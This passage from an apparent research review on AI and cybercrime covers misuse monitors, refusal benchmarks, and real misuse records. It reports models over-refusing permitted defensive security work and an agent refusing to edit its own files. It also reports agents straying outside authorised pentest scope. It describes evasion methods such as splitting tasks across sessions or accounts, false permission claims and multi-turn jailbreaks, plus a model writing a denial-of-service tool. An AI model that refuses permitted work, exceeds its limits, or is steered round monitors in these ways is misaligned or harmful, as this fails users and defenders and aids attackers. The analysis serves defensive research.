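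One proposed defence, Magnet, keeps a record for each user. Experts first list the capabilities each type of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the assistant's answers and ticks off any listed capability they provided. Ticks stay on the user's record, and the system flags the user once the record covers a large enough share of one of the lists. Ordinary work adds few ticks or none, and asking for the same thing twice adds nothing. The user's stated reasons have no effect because the model never reads the requests.

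On a test set of 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and Magnet caught 75.0%. A simpler detector, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and Magnet's checklist added a little more. The checklist works only for attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts.

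In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from tracking users over time instead of judging single prompts, using questions about biology and cybersecurity. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Tracking users raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger monitoring model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller one that already had special training. Precision fell when a user's few harmful requests were mixed in with many ordinary ones.

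All of these methods depend on knowing which requests come from the same person. In the invented example, five requests from one account gave a probability of 20%. If they come from five accounts that the provider cannot connect, the probability for each account stays at 0.3%. If one company receives two of the requests and another receives the other three, the first would calculate 0.9% and the second 2.6%. In both cases, no provider can link enough of the evidence to act on it.

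Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that effective defences then need something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, barriers to creating new ones or control over how people use the answers. Each of these would require honest users to reveal more about themselves or put up with more obstacles.

Companies can sometimes connect separate accounts. OpenAI's October 2025 report also describes a group of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to concentrate on one kind of job. Many were active in the same narrow periods, and OpenAI identified and banned them as a cluster. Links between companies are harder to find. The same report mentions users who planned to take work from ChatGPT to another company's model, but OpenAI could not tell whether they had done so. In one case, OpenAI did connect an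 influence operation exposed by Anthropic to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before, but only because Anthropic had published its findings, and by then the operators had already used both companies' models.

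## How refusals are measured, for harmful and for legitimate requests

The refusal rates in the MoCHA study came from a benchmark, a fixed set of requests with a fixed method for marking the answers. Changing the requests or the marking method can shift the same model's score by tens of percentage points. A benchmark needs malicious requests to measure how often a model helps with harm, and legitimate ones to measure how often it refuses ordinary work.

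### From a request to a score

Researchers begin by collecting requests, which they may write themselves, take from public sources or generate with an AI model. They send each request to the model they are testing, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or not. The judge can be a person, another AI model with written instructions, or a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help". If the judge labels 300 of 400 answers as refusals, the refusal rate is 75%. Papers about jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of requests for which the judge labels the attack a success. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor useful to an attacker.

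Any mistakes by the judge end up in the score. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used a list of phrases to detect refusals, and three of the researchers also labelled 200 answers by hand. They labelled 35% of the answers as refusals, while the phrase list flagged 50%. The two methods agreed on 80% of the answers, which implies that the list wrongly flagged about 35 and missed about five refusals. The list probably overcounted partly because it included phrases such as "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file would naturally contain.

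### Declining, complying and producing code that works

A model that complies with a malicious request may still fail to help. Suppose someone asks three models for a program that secretly records what another person types. The first model declines, the second writes a program that crashes as soon as it starts, and the third writes one that works. A benchmark that counts only refusals scores the second and third models the same. To tell them apart, someone has to read the code or run it in a closed test environment.

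JAWS-Bench, one of the thirteen benchmarks that Young and Moody reviewed, checks in turn whether a coding agent complied, whether the attack succeeded, whether the code was free of syntax errors and whether it ran. When the agents were given only a written request, they accepted 61% of the attacks on average, and 27% ran from start to finish.

MalwareBench, from *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), grades the models' answers as well as counting refusals. The researchers wrote 320 malicious coding requests by hand and sent them to 29 models, all now out of date. On average, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests, and 39.92% when the researchers combined them with known jailbreaks. The 39.92% figure is only approximate, because the paper also gives averages with jailbreaks of 51.50% for coding models and 41.47% for general ones, and the overall average must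 fall between those two.

Refusals scored 0 for quality, and other answers scored from 1 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 4 (a full explanation with well-developed code). With GPT-4o as the judge, an older coding model called StarCoder refused 32% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 34%, but StarCoder's average score was 0.95 and Llama's was 1.95. Without the refusals, the averages work out to about 1.4 and 2.9, so much of what StarCoder wrote was useless to an attacker, while Llama's typical answer included at least some code.

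Risk can therefore grow even while the refusal rate stays constant. If a developer replaces a weak model with a stronger one that refuses just as often, more of the answers it does give will contain working code. Young and Moody note that in tests with RedCode, another benchmark in their review, GPT-4 produced more effective harmful software than weaker models of the time.

### Thirteen sets of requests

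The sets in Young and Moody's review date from 2023 to 2025. The smallest has 100 requests, of which only about ten concern malicious software, and the largest has 12,662, which AI models generated. A larger set reduces random error. If a model refuses 80% of a random sample of 100 requests, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, and with 12,662 requests it is less than one. But a large set can still be unrepresentative. The 12,662 requests are variations on ten types of attack, so even a precise refusal rate on them is weak evidence of how often a model would refuse requests for other types.

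The table shows four of the sets, with the results that their makers reported.

| Request set | Number of requests | What the requests are like | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Short, openly harmful instructions, about a quarter of them for code | Models refused nearly all |
| RMCBench | 473 | Malicious coding requests, some of which supply existing code to complete or change | Models refused 28.71% on average |
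| CIRCLE | 1,260 | Tasks that would use up a computer's processing power, memory or disk space | GPT-4.1 refused 0.5% and o4-mini 7.1% |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,559 | Innocent-looking requests from software developers | Models produced malicious code for 12.7% to 43.8% |

These results do not contradict one another, because the researchers tested different models with different requests. Scam2Prompt measures cases in which a developer asks for something ordinary and the model writes code that contains the address of a scam website. As with insecure code, the user is a victim rather than someone misusing the model, so refusing the request would not solve the problem.

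Scores also depend on how many of the requests ask for a program rather than an explanation, such as how a type of malicious software spreads. Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for harmful explanations but complied far more often when the matching request was for code. The gap between a model's two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. These figures come from their unpublished companion study, so outsiders cannot yet check its requests or its marking.

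A gap of that kind would distort comparisons between benchmarks. *Code as a Weapon*, a second paper by Young and Moody (2026), used five AI models to sort the requests in eight of the thirteen sets by type. AdvBench had 123 requests for code and 393 for explanations, with four left undecided, while all 473 in RMCBench were for code. A model that refused 95% of requests for explanations and 50% of requests for code would score about 84% on AdvBench and 50% on RMCBench. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that RMCBench used cleverer attacks.

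Young and Moody argue that coding models should meet a higher standard than general chat assistants, because a coding model that complies can produce a working weapon, while an explanation from a chat assistant still leaves the user with work to do. The JAWS-Bench results weaken this argument for models whose code often fails, but such models are becoming rarer.

### Whether the judges agree

None of the thirteen sets came with a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Chance can produce a lot of agreement. Two judges who each labelled 90% of answers as refusals at random would still agree on 82% of them. The formula corrects for this:

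κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, which is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same label to an answer, averaged over all the answers. Five judges form ten pairs, so if four say "refusal" and one disagrees, six of the ten pairs agree, which gives 0.6 for that answer. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With two labels, it is the sum of the squares of the two labels' overall shares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

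In *Code as a Weapon*, five judges sorted requests into those for code and those for explanations. Their observed agreement was 0.904 and the chance agreement works out to about 0.59, so kappa was 0.767, which counts as "substantial" on a common scale. This kappa does not show that any refusal labels are reliable, because the judges were not labeling refusals. It also leaves out 123 of the 6,675 requests, because the service that ran one of the judges refused to process them. These were false refusals, since the researchers only wanted the requests sorted.

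Kappa can be misleading when almost all the labels are the same. Suppose the observed agreement among five judges is 90%. If half of their labels are refusals, kappa is 0.8. If 95% are refusals, chance agreement rises to 90.5% and kappa falls to about −0.05, although the judges agree just as often. Young and Moody had this problem with four of their eight sets. On MalwareBench's 320 requests, observed agreement was 98.9% and kappa was −0.006. A test of a model that refuses nearly everything would have the same problem, so a benchmark should report observed agreement as well as kappa.

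Judges can also agree and be wrong, especially if they are AI models with similar training. Li and colleagues had three AI judges mark the answers of the 29 models they tested. The average refusal rate was 45% with GPT-4o as the judge, 63% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 41% with Llama 3.3. They also compared the judges with human experts on 300 answers. In about 25% of cases, GPT-4o-mini missed an attacker's success that the experts had recorded, and in about 1% it recorded one that they had not. Errors of that size could explain most of the extra refusals it counted.

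People seem to do better at this task. The three labellers in *Defensive Refusal Bias* reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether an answer was a refusal. Comparing an automatic judge with human labels on even a few hundred answers would show how far to trust it, provided the sample resembles the answers the judge will mark.

### Repeated attempts and long conversations

Most benchmarks send each request once, but a user can ask again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can bring a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

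1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the researchers say how many attempts they allowed.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of answers per request affects the results for Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. The test used 50 harmful requests on various subjects, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, neither a phrase list nor a stricter AI judge recorded any successes. With 100 answers per request, the phrase list recorded at least one success for every request, and the stricter judge for half of them.

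Some of those successes may be false, because more answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passed 0.7% of answers, then with 100 independent attempts per request it would report a success for about half of the requests, even if the model never helped. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent and unrelated text among the answers. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model would refuse the next time.

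The choice of judge had an even larger effect in their comparison of eight types of jailbreak on three small models. One type had the highest success rate according to the phrase list, at 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), and the lowest according to the stricter judge, at four of 150 (2.7%). On one of the models, 31 of 50 answers merely repeated the request. The phrase list counted these as successes because they contained no refusal. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the stricter judge against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate, but 96.0% is clearly far too high.

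Users can also continue a conversation after a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, tested fifteen closed models from five companies with single prompts and in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The rate was higher in conversations for Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%, up from 2.19%), GPT-5.4 (24.68%, up from 2.74%), and Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%, up from 18.10%).

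All three of Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), Nova 2 Lite's rate for single prompts was 34.1%, about the same as that of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all fifteen models and that version of Grok had the highest. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode lowered its rate in conversations by almost 45 percentage points. A model's score can therefore be wrong for the version someone is using.

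The Cisco tests covered many subjects, and profanity was among the content types where single prompts most often succeeded, so GPT-5.4's 24.68% does not measure a criminal's chance of obtaining a malicious script. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and monitoring that surround them in products. The study used about 97 conversations per model, with several attacks in each, and attacks within one conversation are not independent. The single prompts were a separate set, so differences between the two sets may account for part of each gap between single-prompt and conversation results. The large changes in ranking are still a good reason to test with both single prompts and conversations. MoCHA found big differences between the two for malicious code in particular.

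### When models refuse legitimate work

None of these tests counts false refusals. In 2024 Meta added harmless security requests that resemble malicious ones to its CyberSecEval benchmark. It defined a model's false refusal rate as the share of these requests that the model declines. Researchers usually write such requests for the test, so the requests may not closely resemble what security staff ask.

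Campbell and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, instead used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the organisers permit this work, the researchers counted every refusal as an error. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

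The models most often refused requests for some of the most useful defensive work. They refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack, and 34.3% of prompts about analysing malicious software. They refused no prompts about analysing logs. A defender responding to an attack may have no time to rephrase a refused prompt, while an attacker can use a model without safeguards.

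The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained one of eleven security keywords, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers sorted the students' own prompts by whether they contained a keyword, so the requests in the two groups probably differed, although the paper describes them as equivalent in meaning. The percentages also imply that only about 120 prompts contained a keyword and that these accounted for roughly one in eight refusals, so most refusals must have had some other cause.

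Another test in the paper supports the same conclusion. A statistical model given a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning distinguished refused prompts from accepted ones fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 equals guessing. One given only the keywords and any claims of authority scored 0.57. The AI models seem to have reacted more to the subject of a request than to particular words, which is harder to fix than a list of banned words would be.

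The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which the students said they had permission, for instance by mentioning the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, because attackers often claim to be security researchers. When the team removed the statements from refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate for this group fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could come from asking twice, since retrying only the refused prompts can lower the rate but not raise it. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a keyword and a claim of authority, appears to rest on about ten prompts.

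The model in the bulk-mail case made the opposite mistake by accepting an unsupported claim and dropping a sound objection. An unverified claim of permission is weak evidence, so it should rarely change a decision much in either direction.

The phrase list may have exaggerated some of these differences. It marked half of the 200 hand-checked answers as refusals but only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 were almost certainly not a simple random sample. If the team chose equal numbers of marked and unmarked answers, the missed refusals would roughly balance the false ones, and the overall rate would still be about 12%. But about a third of the answers marked as refusals would not be refusals. Those mistakes would probably be most common in answers that discuss malicious software, which would raise the rates for security keywords and malware analysis in particular.

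Newer models still make false refusals. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, describes how Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its own workspace for suspicious outside code, refused to edit them, and made no progress on the task. In tests of coding agents with several 2026 Claude models, *Permission Denied* (2026) recorded 98 trials in which a safeguard intervened, and 73 of those trials ended at that point. All 98 were on 16 of the 89 tasks. Four tasks, including one about breaking a cipher and one about assembling proteins, accounted for nearly half of them.

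Models seem to refuse ordinary programming requests far less often. *SkillShield* (2026) tested six models on 731 routine software tasks, and with each of five existing defences, no model refused any task on safety grounds. The paper's own defence adds written security rules to the model's instructions. Most versions caused almost no refusals, but with one set of rules, drawn from past failures, the model Qwen3 refused 16.3% of the tasks. The overall refusal rate can therefore be low even when the rate for security staff is high, and a badly written rule can cause models to refuse other users' ordinary requests too.

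Models can refuse often in harmless cases and rarely in dangerous ones. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models security tasks on plainly artificial practice pages that appeared under real organisations' web addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models refused every time. A second test used realistic government, hospital, power and transport websites, where the researchers wanted the agents to refuse. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused. Agents first examined what kind of system they were dealing with and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

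The same study gives each model a usefulness score, which multiplies its success rate on the practice tasks by the share of harmless tasks it did not refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 74%. Only the second test, on realistic sites, showed that this score came from a general tendency to carry out attacks, because the model refused almost nothing there too.

### Judging a request by its technical content

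Campbell and colleagues want models to get better at working out what a user intends. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, published a five-scale framework that leaves out stated intentions, so a user's claim to be on the defending team would make no difference. A written policy turns the ratings into a decision.

The table shows the experts' full ratings for the Windows request mentioned earlier, which asked how to make a script start automatically whenever somebody logs in. An administrator might use this to run a backup script, and an intruder might use it to keep malicious software running after a restart.

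| Scale | Lowest to highest level | Rating of this request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Almost none to nearly full automation of an attack | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Negligible to catastrophic | Low |
| Technical complexity | Work for a non-expert to work for an expert with ten or more years' experience | Work for an apprentice with one to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible to essential | Negligible |
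| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Extremely rare to extremely common | Quite common |

The first two scales estimate how much an attacker would gain, and the last two estimate how much a refusal would hurt defenders. Technical complexity matters to both sides, because an answer to a difficult question gives a beginner, whether attacker or defender, an ability that would otherwise take years to acquire.

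Whether a model should help depends on the policy applied to the ratings. The strictest policy that Linder and colleagues describe allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. This policy would reject the Windows request because its defensive benefit is negligible, even though its risk is low. Linder and colleagues also outline policies that use all five ratings, and such a policy could allow the request if it gave enough weight to legitimate use.

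The strict policy would refuse harmless requests if a developer applied it to everything. The experts also rated the defensive benefit of converting a folder of photographs to another format as negligible, because the task has nothing to do with security. A developer would first have to separate security requests from all the others, which is often hard with automation scripts.

The ratings are partly a matter of opinion. Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement about how much a request contributes to an attack, but their experts disagreed about whether one data-extraction task needed an apprentice or a more experienced practitioner. They also describe the Windows request as having "meaningful defensive relevance", which does not fit the rating of negligible. If a policy depends on that rating, raising it one level could lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

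The framework rates one request at a time, so someone can split a project into requests that each get a low rating. It also gives the same ratings to writing a script for a user and to running it for them, although Linder and colleagues suggest that a later version could separate the two. So far, they have supported the framework with worked examples instead of measured refusal rates. A fair test would apply one fixed policy to both malicious and legitimate requests and count the errors on each. The developer would also need a model to produce the ratings automatically, and researchers would have to check its ratings against those of human experts, as they should with any other judge.

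## What records of real misuse show

Researchers write the requests in a benchmark and have to guess what criminals would ask for. An AI company can look at what banned users asked its models, and investigators sometimes find the logs that coding tools leave on users' machines. In 2026, Anthropic and Cisco Talos each published a study of such records.

### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on computer security. The company's automated safeguards and investigators found these accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts for similar activity in the same year, but the study covers only those with enough detail on record to identify the user's methods.

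Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue sorts methods by tactic, the attacker's goal, and by technique, the way the attacker pursues it. If a thief ran the accounting firm's nightly copying script, an analyst would file it under the technique "automated exfiltration", which serves the tactic of getting data out of a network. The researchers found 13,873 matches across the 832 accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account was used to seek help with 16 techniques.

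| What users sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly by writing malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of this was programming done before an attack, including custom scripts and automated account management. Far fewer users wanted help with decisions inside a network they had already entered. The figures count what people used the model for, so they don't show how many of the planned attacks took place.

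### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points:** how clear the user's bad intent was, how skilled the user seemed, and whether the user tried to avoid detection
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points:** how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for coding agents and other interfaces that can automate actions
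- **Impact, up to 30 points:** the actual or potential consequences of the model's help

Security analysts traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the result zero. This makes sense for judging whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any of the three fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention. One of their examples is a user who clearly means harm and has built working malicious software, but has no known victim. This case might score 30 for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Multiplying the scores would give zero, while adding them gives 55. Their other example is an inexperienced user who produces a dangerous program by experimenting, with no bad intent.

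Once the points are added, the total no longer predicts anything in particular. An account with 10, 20 and 25 points also scores 55, even though its user may have intended little harm but caused a lot. Guru and colleagues accept this drawback and describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is.

The average score was 46.8, but the 54 accounts that had sought help with moving through a network averaged 56.4. No other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as well. The scoring method may explain part of this link, since work inside a victim's network would tend to earn more points for impact.

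### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they say better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Nearly all of the rise seems to have been from low risk to medium. Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, an annual study of data breaches, analysed 793 of Anthropic's banned users and found fewer than 1% in the high or critical tiers. If the tiers meant the same in both studies, the boundary between low and medium lay near the middle of the scores, where a small change can reclassify many accounts. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would raise the share above the boundary from 33% to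 56%.

Better detection could produce an increase of that size in two ways. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the ratings, so a more sensitive detector could raise a user's score even if the user behaved as before. Detection also determines which accounts Anthropic bans, so if it became better at spotting people inside a victim's network, more of them would enter the sample.

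Searches for valid accounts on a compromised system rose 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while requests to develop capabilities fell 12%. These changes may mean that more users had already broken into a system, but they could also reflect which accounts Anthropic caught.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing. The percentages can't show this, because they describe the make-up of a selected group of banned accounts. Finding the rate of misuse would require counting all misusers, including those Anthropic missed, and all users.

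### Logs that hackers left exposed

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save the user's prompts on the computer where they run. The logs that Cisco Talos studied were records of this kind, which hackers had exposed by mistake. Besides the bulk-mail platform, they showed people writing malicious software, running scams or looking for security flaws.

Talos concluded that the models' safeguards provided little protection, whichever company's model the hackers used. The hackers often split up tasks or made unverified claims that they had permission, and Talos found no sophisticated tricks.

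The models did refuse some requests. One declined to help with a form designed to collect employees' passwords, and it asked the same user for written authorisation before it would attack a company's live website. In other conversations, it accepted that user's claim to have permission without proof. Another operator met repeated refusals and switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work, so the refusals only delayed the operator.

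Some of the people in the logs were probably doing nothing wrong. One was taking part in a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. This user had told the model which systems they were allowed to test and which to leave alone, and collected more than 40 findings. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who test security for a living.

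In one operation that stole passwords and other credentials, Talos recovered the operator's instructions to the model and the resulting tools but no conversation, so nobody can tell what the model refused. In another, where hijacked computers mined cryptocurrency, the recovered conversations do not directly link the model to the mining tools. Axios reported that some hackers appeared to be using stolen business accounts, in which case the provider's records would point to the wrong customer.

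Talos does not say how many requests the collection contains or how many the models refused, so no refusal rate supports its verdict on safeguards. The way the logs came to light probably makes the safeguards look worse than they are, because someone who gets an immediate refusal and gives up leaves a short log and no criminal tools for investigators to find. But careful criminals don't leave their logs online, and they may be better at getting help than the people in this collection. Anthropic's sample leaves out anyone the company didn't catch.

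### A refusal that came too late

In one of the Talos cases, an operator asked a model for a denial-of-service tool, which makes a website or server unusable by having many devices flood it with traffic. The operator said they wanted to test the protection on their own home network. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the tool. The operator's questions suggested that they had little understanding of how the tool worked.

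After the model finished the basic tool, the operator complained that some devices were not connecting to it properly. The devices were Android televisions, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them, far more than most people own. The model began to object, and its objections grew stronger as the operator insisted that the devices were only simulated. By then, the model had already delivered the basic functions.

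The best evidence of the operator's purpose appeared only when the tool needed fixing. At the start, the operator's story was plausible and the model had seen no sign of the televisions. The model could have asked for proof of ownership before writing anything, but honest people testing their own networks would have had to provide it too.

The late refusal still made each fix harder, because the operator couldn't repair the software alone and had to keep persuading the model to continue. A skilled programmer could have finished the tool without the model.

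Talos writes that the operator seemed to control the televisions already. If so, the model helped someone use hijacked devices but did not help hijack them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes the operator as "eventually controlling" the televisions, which could suggest that the model's tool had captured them and that the model helped more than it did.

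### Why permission claims seem to work for criminals and fail for defenders

In the Talos logs, people often got help by saying that they had permission. Yet in the cyber defence competition, models refused students about twice as often when the students mentioned that they had permission. Such statements resemble common jailbreaks, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may also alert a model that a request is sensitive.

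The two findings can both be right, because the studies counted different things. The competition data contain one answer to each prompt, and every refusal counts. The people in the Talos logs could argue, rephrase and try again the next day, and an investigator who reads the whole log finds the attempt that worked. A claim that fails four times and succeeds on the fifth would count as an 80% refusal rate in one study and a successful bypass in the other. Campbell and colleagues also tested models from 2024, while Talos examined logs from newer coding agents, which may respond to such claims differently.

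People may mostly claim permission when a request already looks suspicious, since hardly anyone says "I am allowed to do this" before asking for help with a spreadsheet. That could also explain the difference, because prompts with such claims would have a high refusal rate even if the claims themselves made refusal less likely. The invented figures below show how.

| Type of request | Refused without a claim | Refused with a claim |
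|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 20 of 50 (40%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Routine | 95 of 950 (10%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| All requests | 115 of 1,000 (11.5%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

In this example, a claim of permission lowers the refusal rate for both types of request, but the overall refusal rate is almost twice as high for requests with claims as for those without. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The totals are close to those from the competition, so the competition's figures could have the same explanation.

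One comparison in the competition data counts against this explanation. Among prompts with a security keyword, the refusal rate was 28.7% without a claim of permission and 50% with one, though very few prompts had both a keyword and a claim. A better test would add a claim of permission to a random half of a set of requests and send the whole set to current models. The set would need both malicious and legitimate requests, because a model that complied whenever a user claimed permission would do well on the legitimate ones.

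### What the records can say about uplift

Uplift depends on what a person could have done without the model, and neither set of records shows that. Verizon addressed this indirectly by counting how many known malicious programs or attack tools already used each technique that Anthropic's banned users had asked about. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that at most one known program or tool used them. Similarly, OpenAI found in the case it published in October 2025 that its models had given the group nothing beyond what public sources offered. Most of these users were probably saving time, or getting a program they could not have written, rather than learning a secret method.

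Data on actual breaches are less clear. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving attackers access, made up 44% of the break-in methods that users banned by Anthropic asked about. But Verizon found that the share of breaches that began with phishing had barely changed in recent years. Its data cover attacks on organisations, so they would not include a rise in fraud against individuals. The share of breaches in which attackers exploited software flaws rose from 18% to 32% in a year. AI may have contributed, but the breach data don't show which attackers used it.

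### Whether skill still matters

Talos and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much a user's skill matters. Talos concluded that a hacker's existing ability largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Beginners produced tools that worked to some extent but could not improve them, while experts built some very capable systems. But in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the most skilled users asked about only slightly more techniques on average than the least skilled (20 versus 16). Guru and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.28 between a user's skill and the rest of the risk score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation.

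Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Anthropic measured how many techniques people asked about and how concerning their activity was. A beginner can ask about 16 techniques and still not end up with a working program. Talos could examine some of the results. In one case, a fairly inexperienced security tester had a model write and run a tool that tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none of them worked.

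The low correlation may also be partly due to how the sample was selected. Anthropic's data covers banned users, so it leaves out beginners who asked for nothing dangerous. The skill grades may also be unreliable, because Claude assigned them based on each user's prompts and use of tools. When a model does most of the programming, a short instruction may come from an expert in a hurry or from someone who doesn't know what else to say.

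"Skill" also covers several abilities, and a model replaces some better than others. The bulk-mail operator knew a lot about sending mail but little about programming. Talos describes the operator of the credential-stealing system as better at running an intrusion than at developing the software for one. That system's target list contained 9,180 internet addresses, and the files recovered from the system came from 54 of them. In both cases, the model supplied the programming for someone who already knew what to do with it. The denial-of-service operator had a clear aim but couldn't diagnose faults, and made much less progress.

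Criminals' own discussions support the view that beginners gain less from AI. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a large archive of cybercrime forum posts for discussions of AI and read more than 3,000 threads closely. They found that AI mostly helped people who could already program, and mainly with ordinary coding. Beginners got little from it compared with the ready-made scripts that already circulate on the forums. These scripts are part of the baseline for measuring uplift, because a model adds little for someone who can download a working tool, even one they could never have written.

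Hughes and colleagues added posts up to July 2026 and found that many more forum users had adopted Claude for coding that year, but beginners still complained that they could not produce anything useful with it. Safeguards appeared more effective in the forum posts than in the Talos logs. From late 2024, users were frustrated that jailbreaks for the main commercial models had become hard to find and often stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make large-scale use by beginners harder.

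The forums and the logs may show different parts of the same activity. People who want a model to discuss crime openly need a jailbreak and may struggle to find one, while those who ask for ordinary software often don't need one. Forum posts are also biased because people with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. The study also doesn't cover organised crime groups or government hackers. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Cisco sells security products, so the warning applies to Talos, though its report also describes many failures.

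### A controlled comparison

Only an experiment can supply the missing baseline. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack to find weaknesses in a computer system. They paired the participants mainly by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to a coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. Participants earned one to eight points for each weakness they demonstrated, depending on its severity.

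| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Participants who found weaknesses on internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who went outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The participant with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the average does not depend on a few exceptional people. This is strong evidence that AI helps people with some experience perform better. However, the best single result came from someone working without AI, and the group without AI found 16 weaknesses that the group with AI missed.

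Yu and colleagues also ran the agent by itself. It scored 76, well above the average for people without AI, but never got into the internal systems. A complete beginner might have done almost as well by starting the agent and waiting. This is a guess based on a single run, because the study did not test beginners. People who worked with the agent often got further into the network than it did alone, which suggests that human judgement still helped.

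The team chose a model that rarely refused authorised security work. The experiment therefore shows how much a capable agent helps when safeguards rarely intervene, and a criminal using a stricter model might gain less. The last row of the table shows a risk for honest users too. Participants had permission to attack only some systems, and those with AI went outside those limits far more often than those without it.

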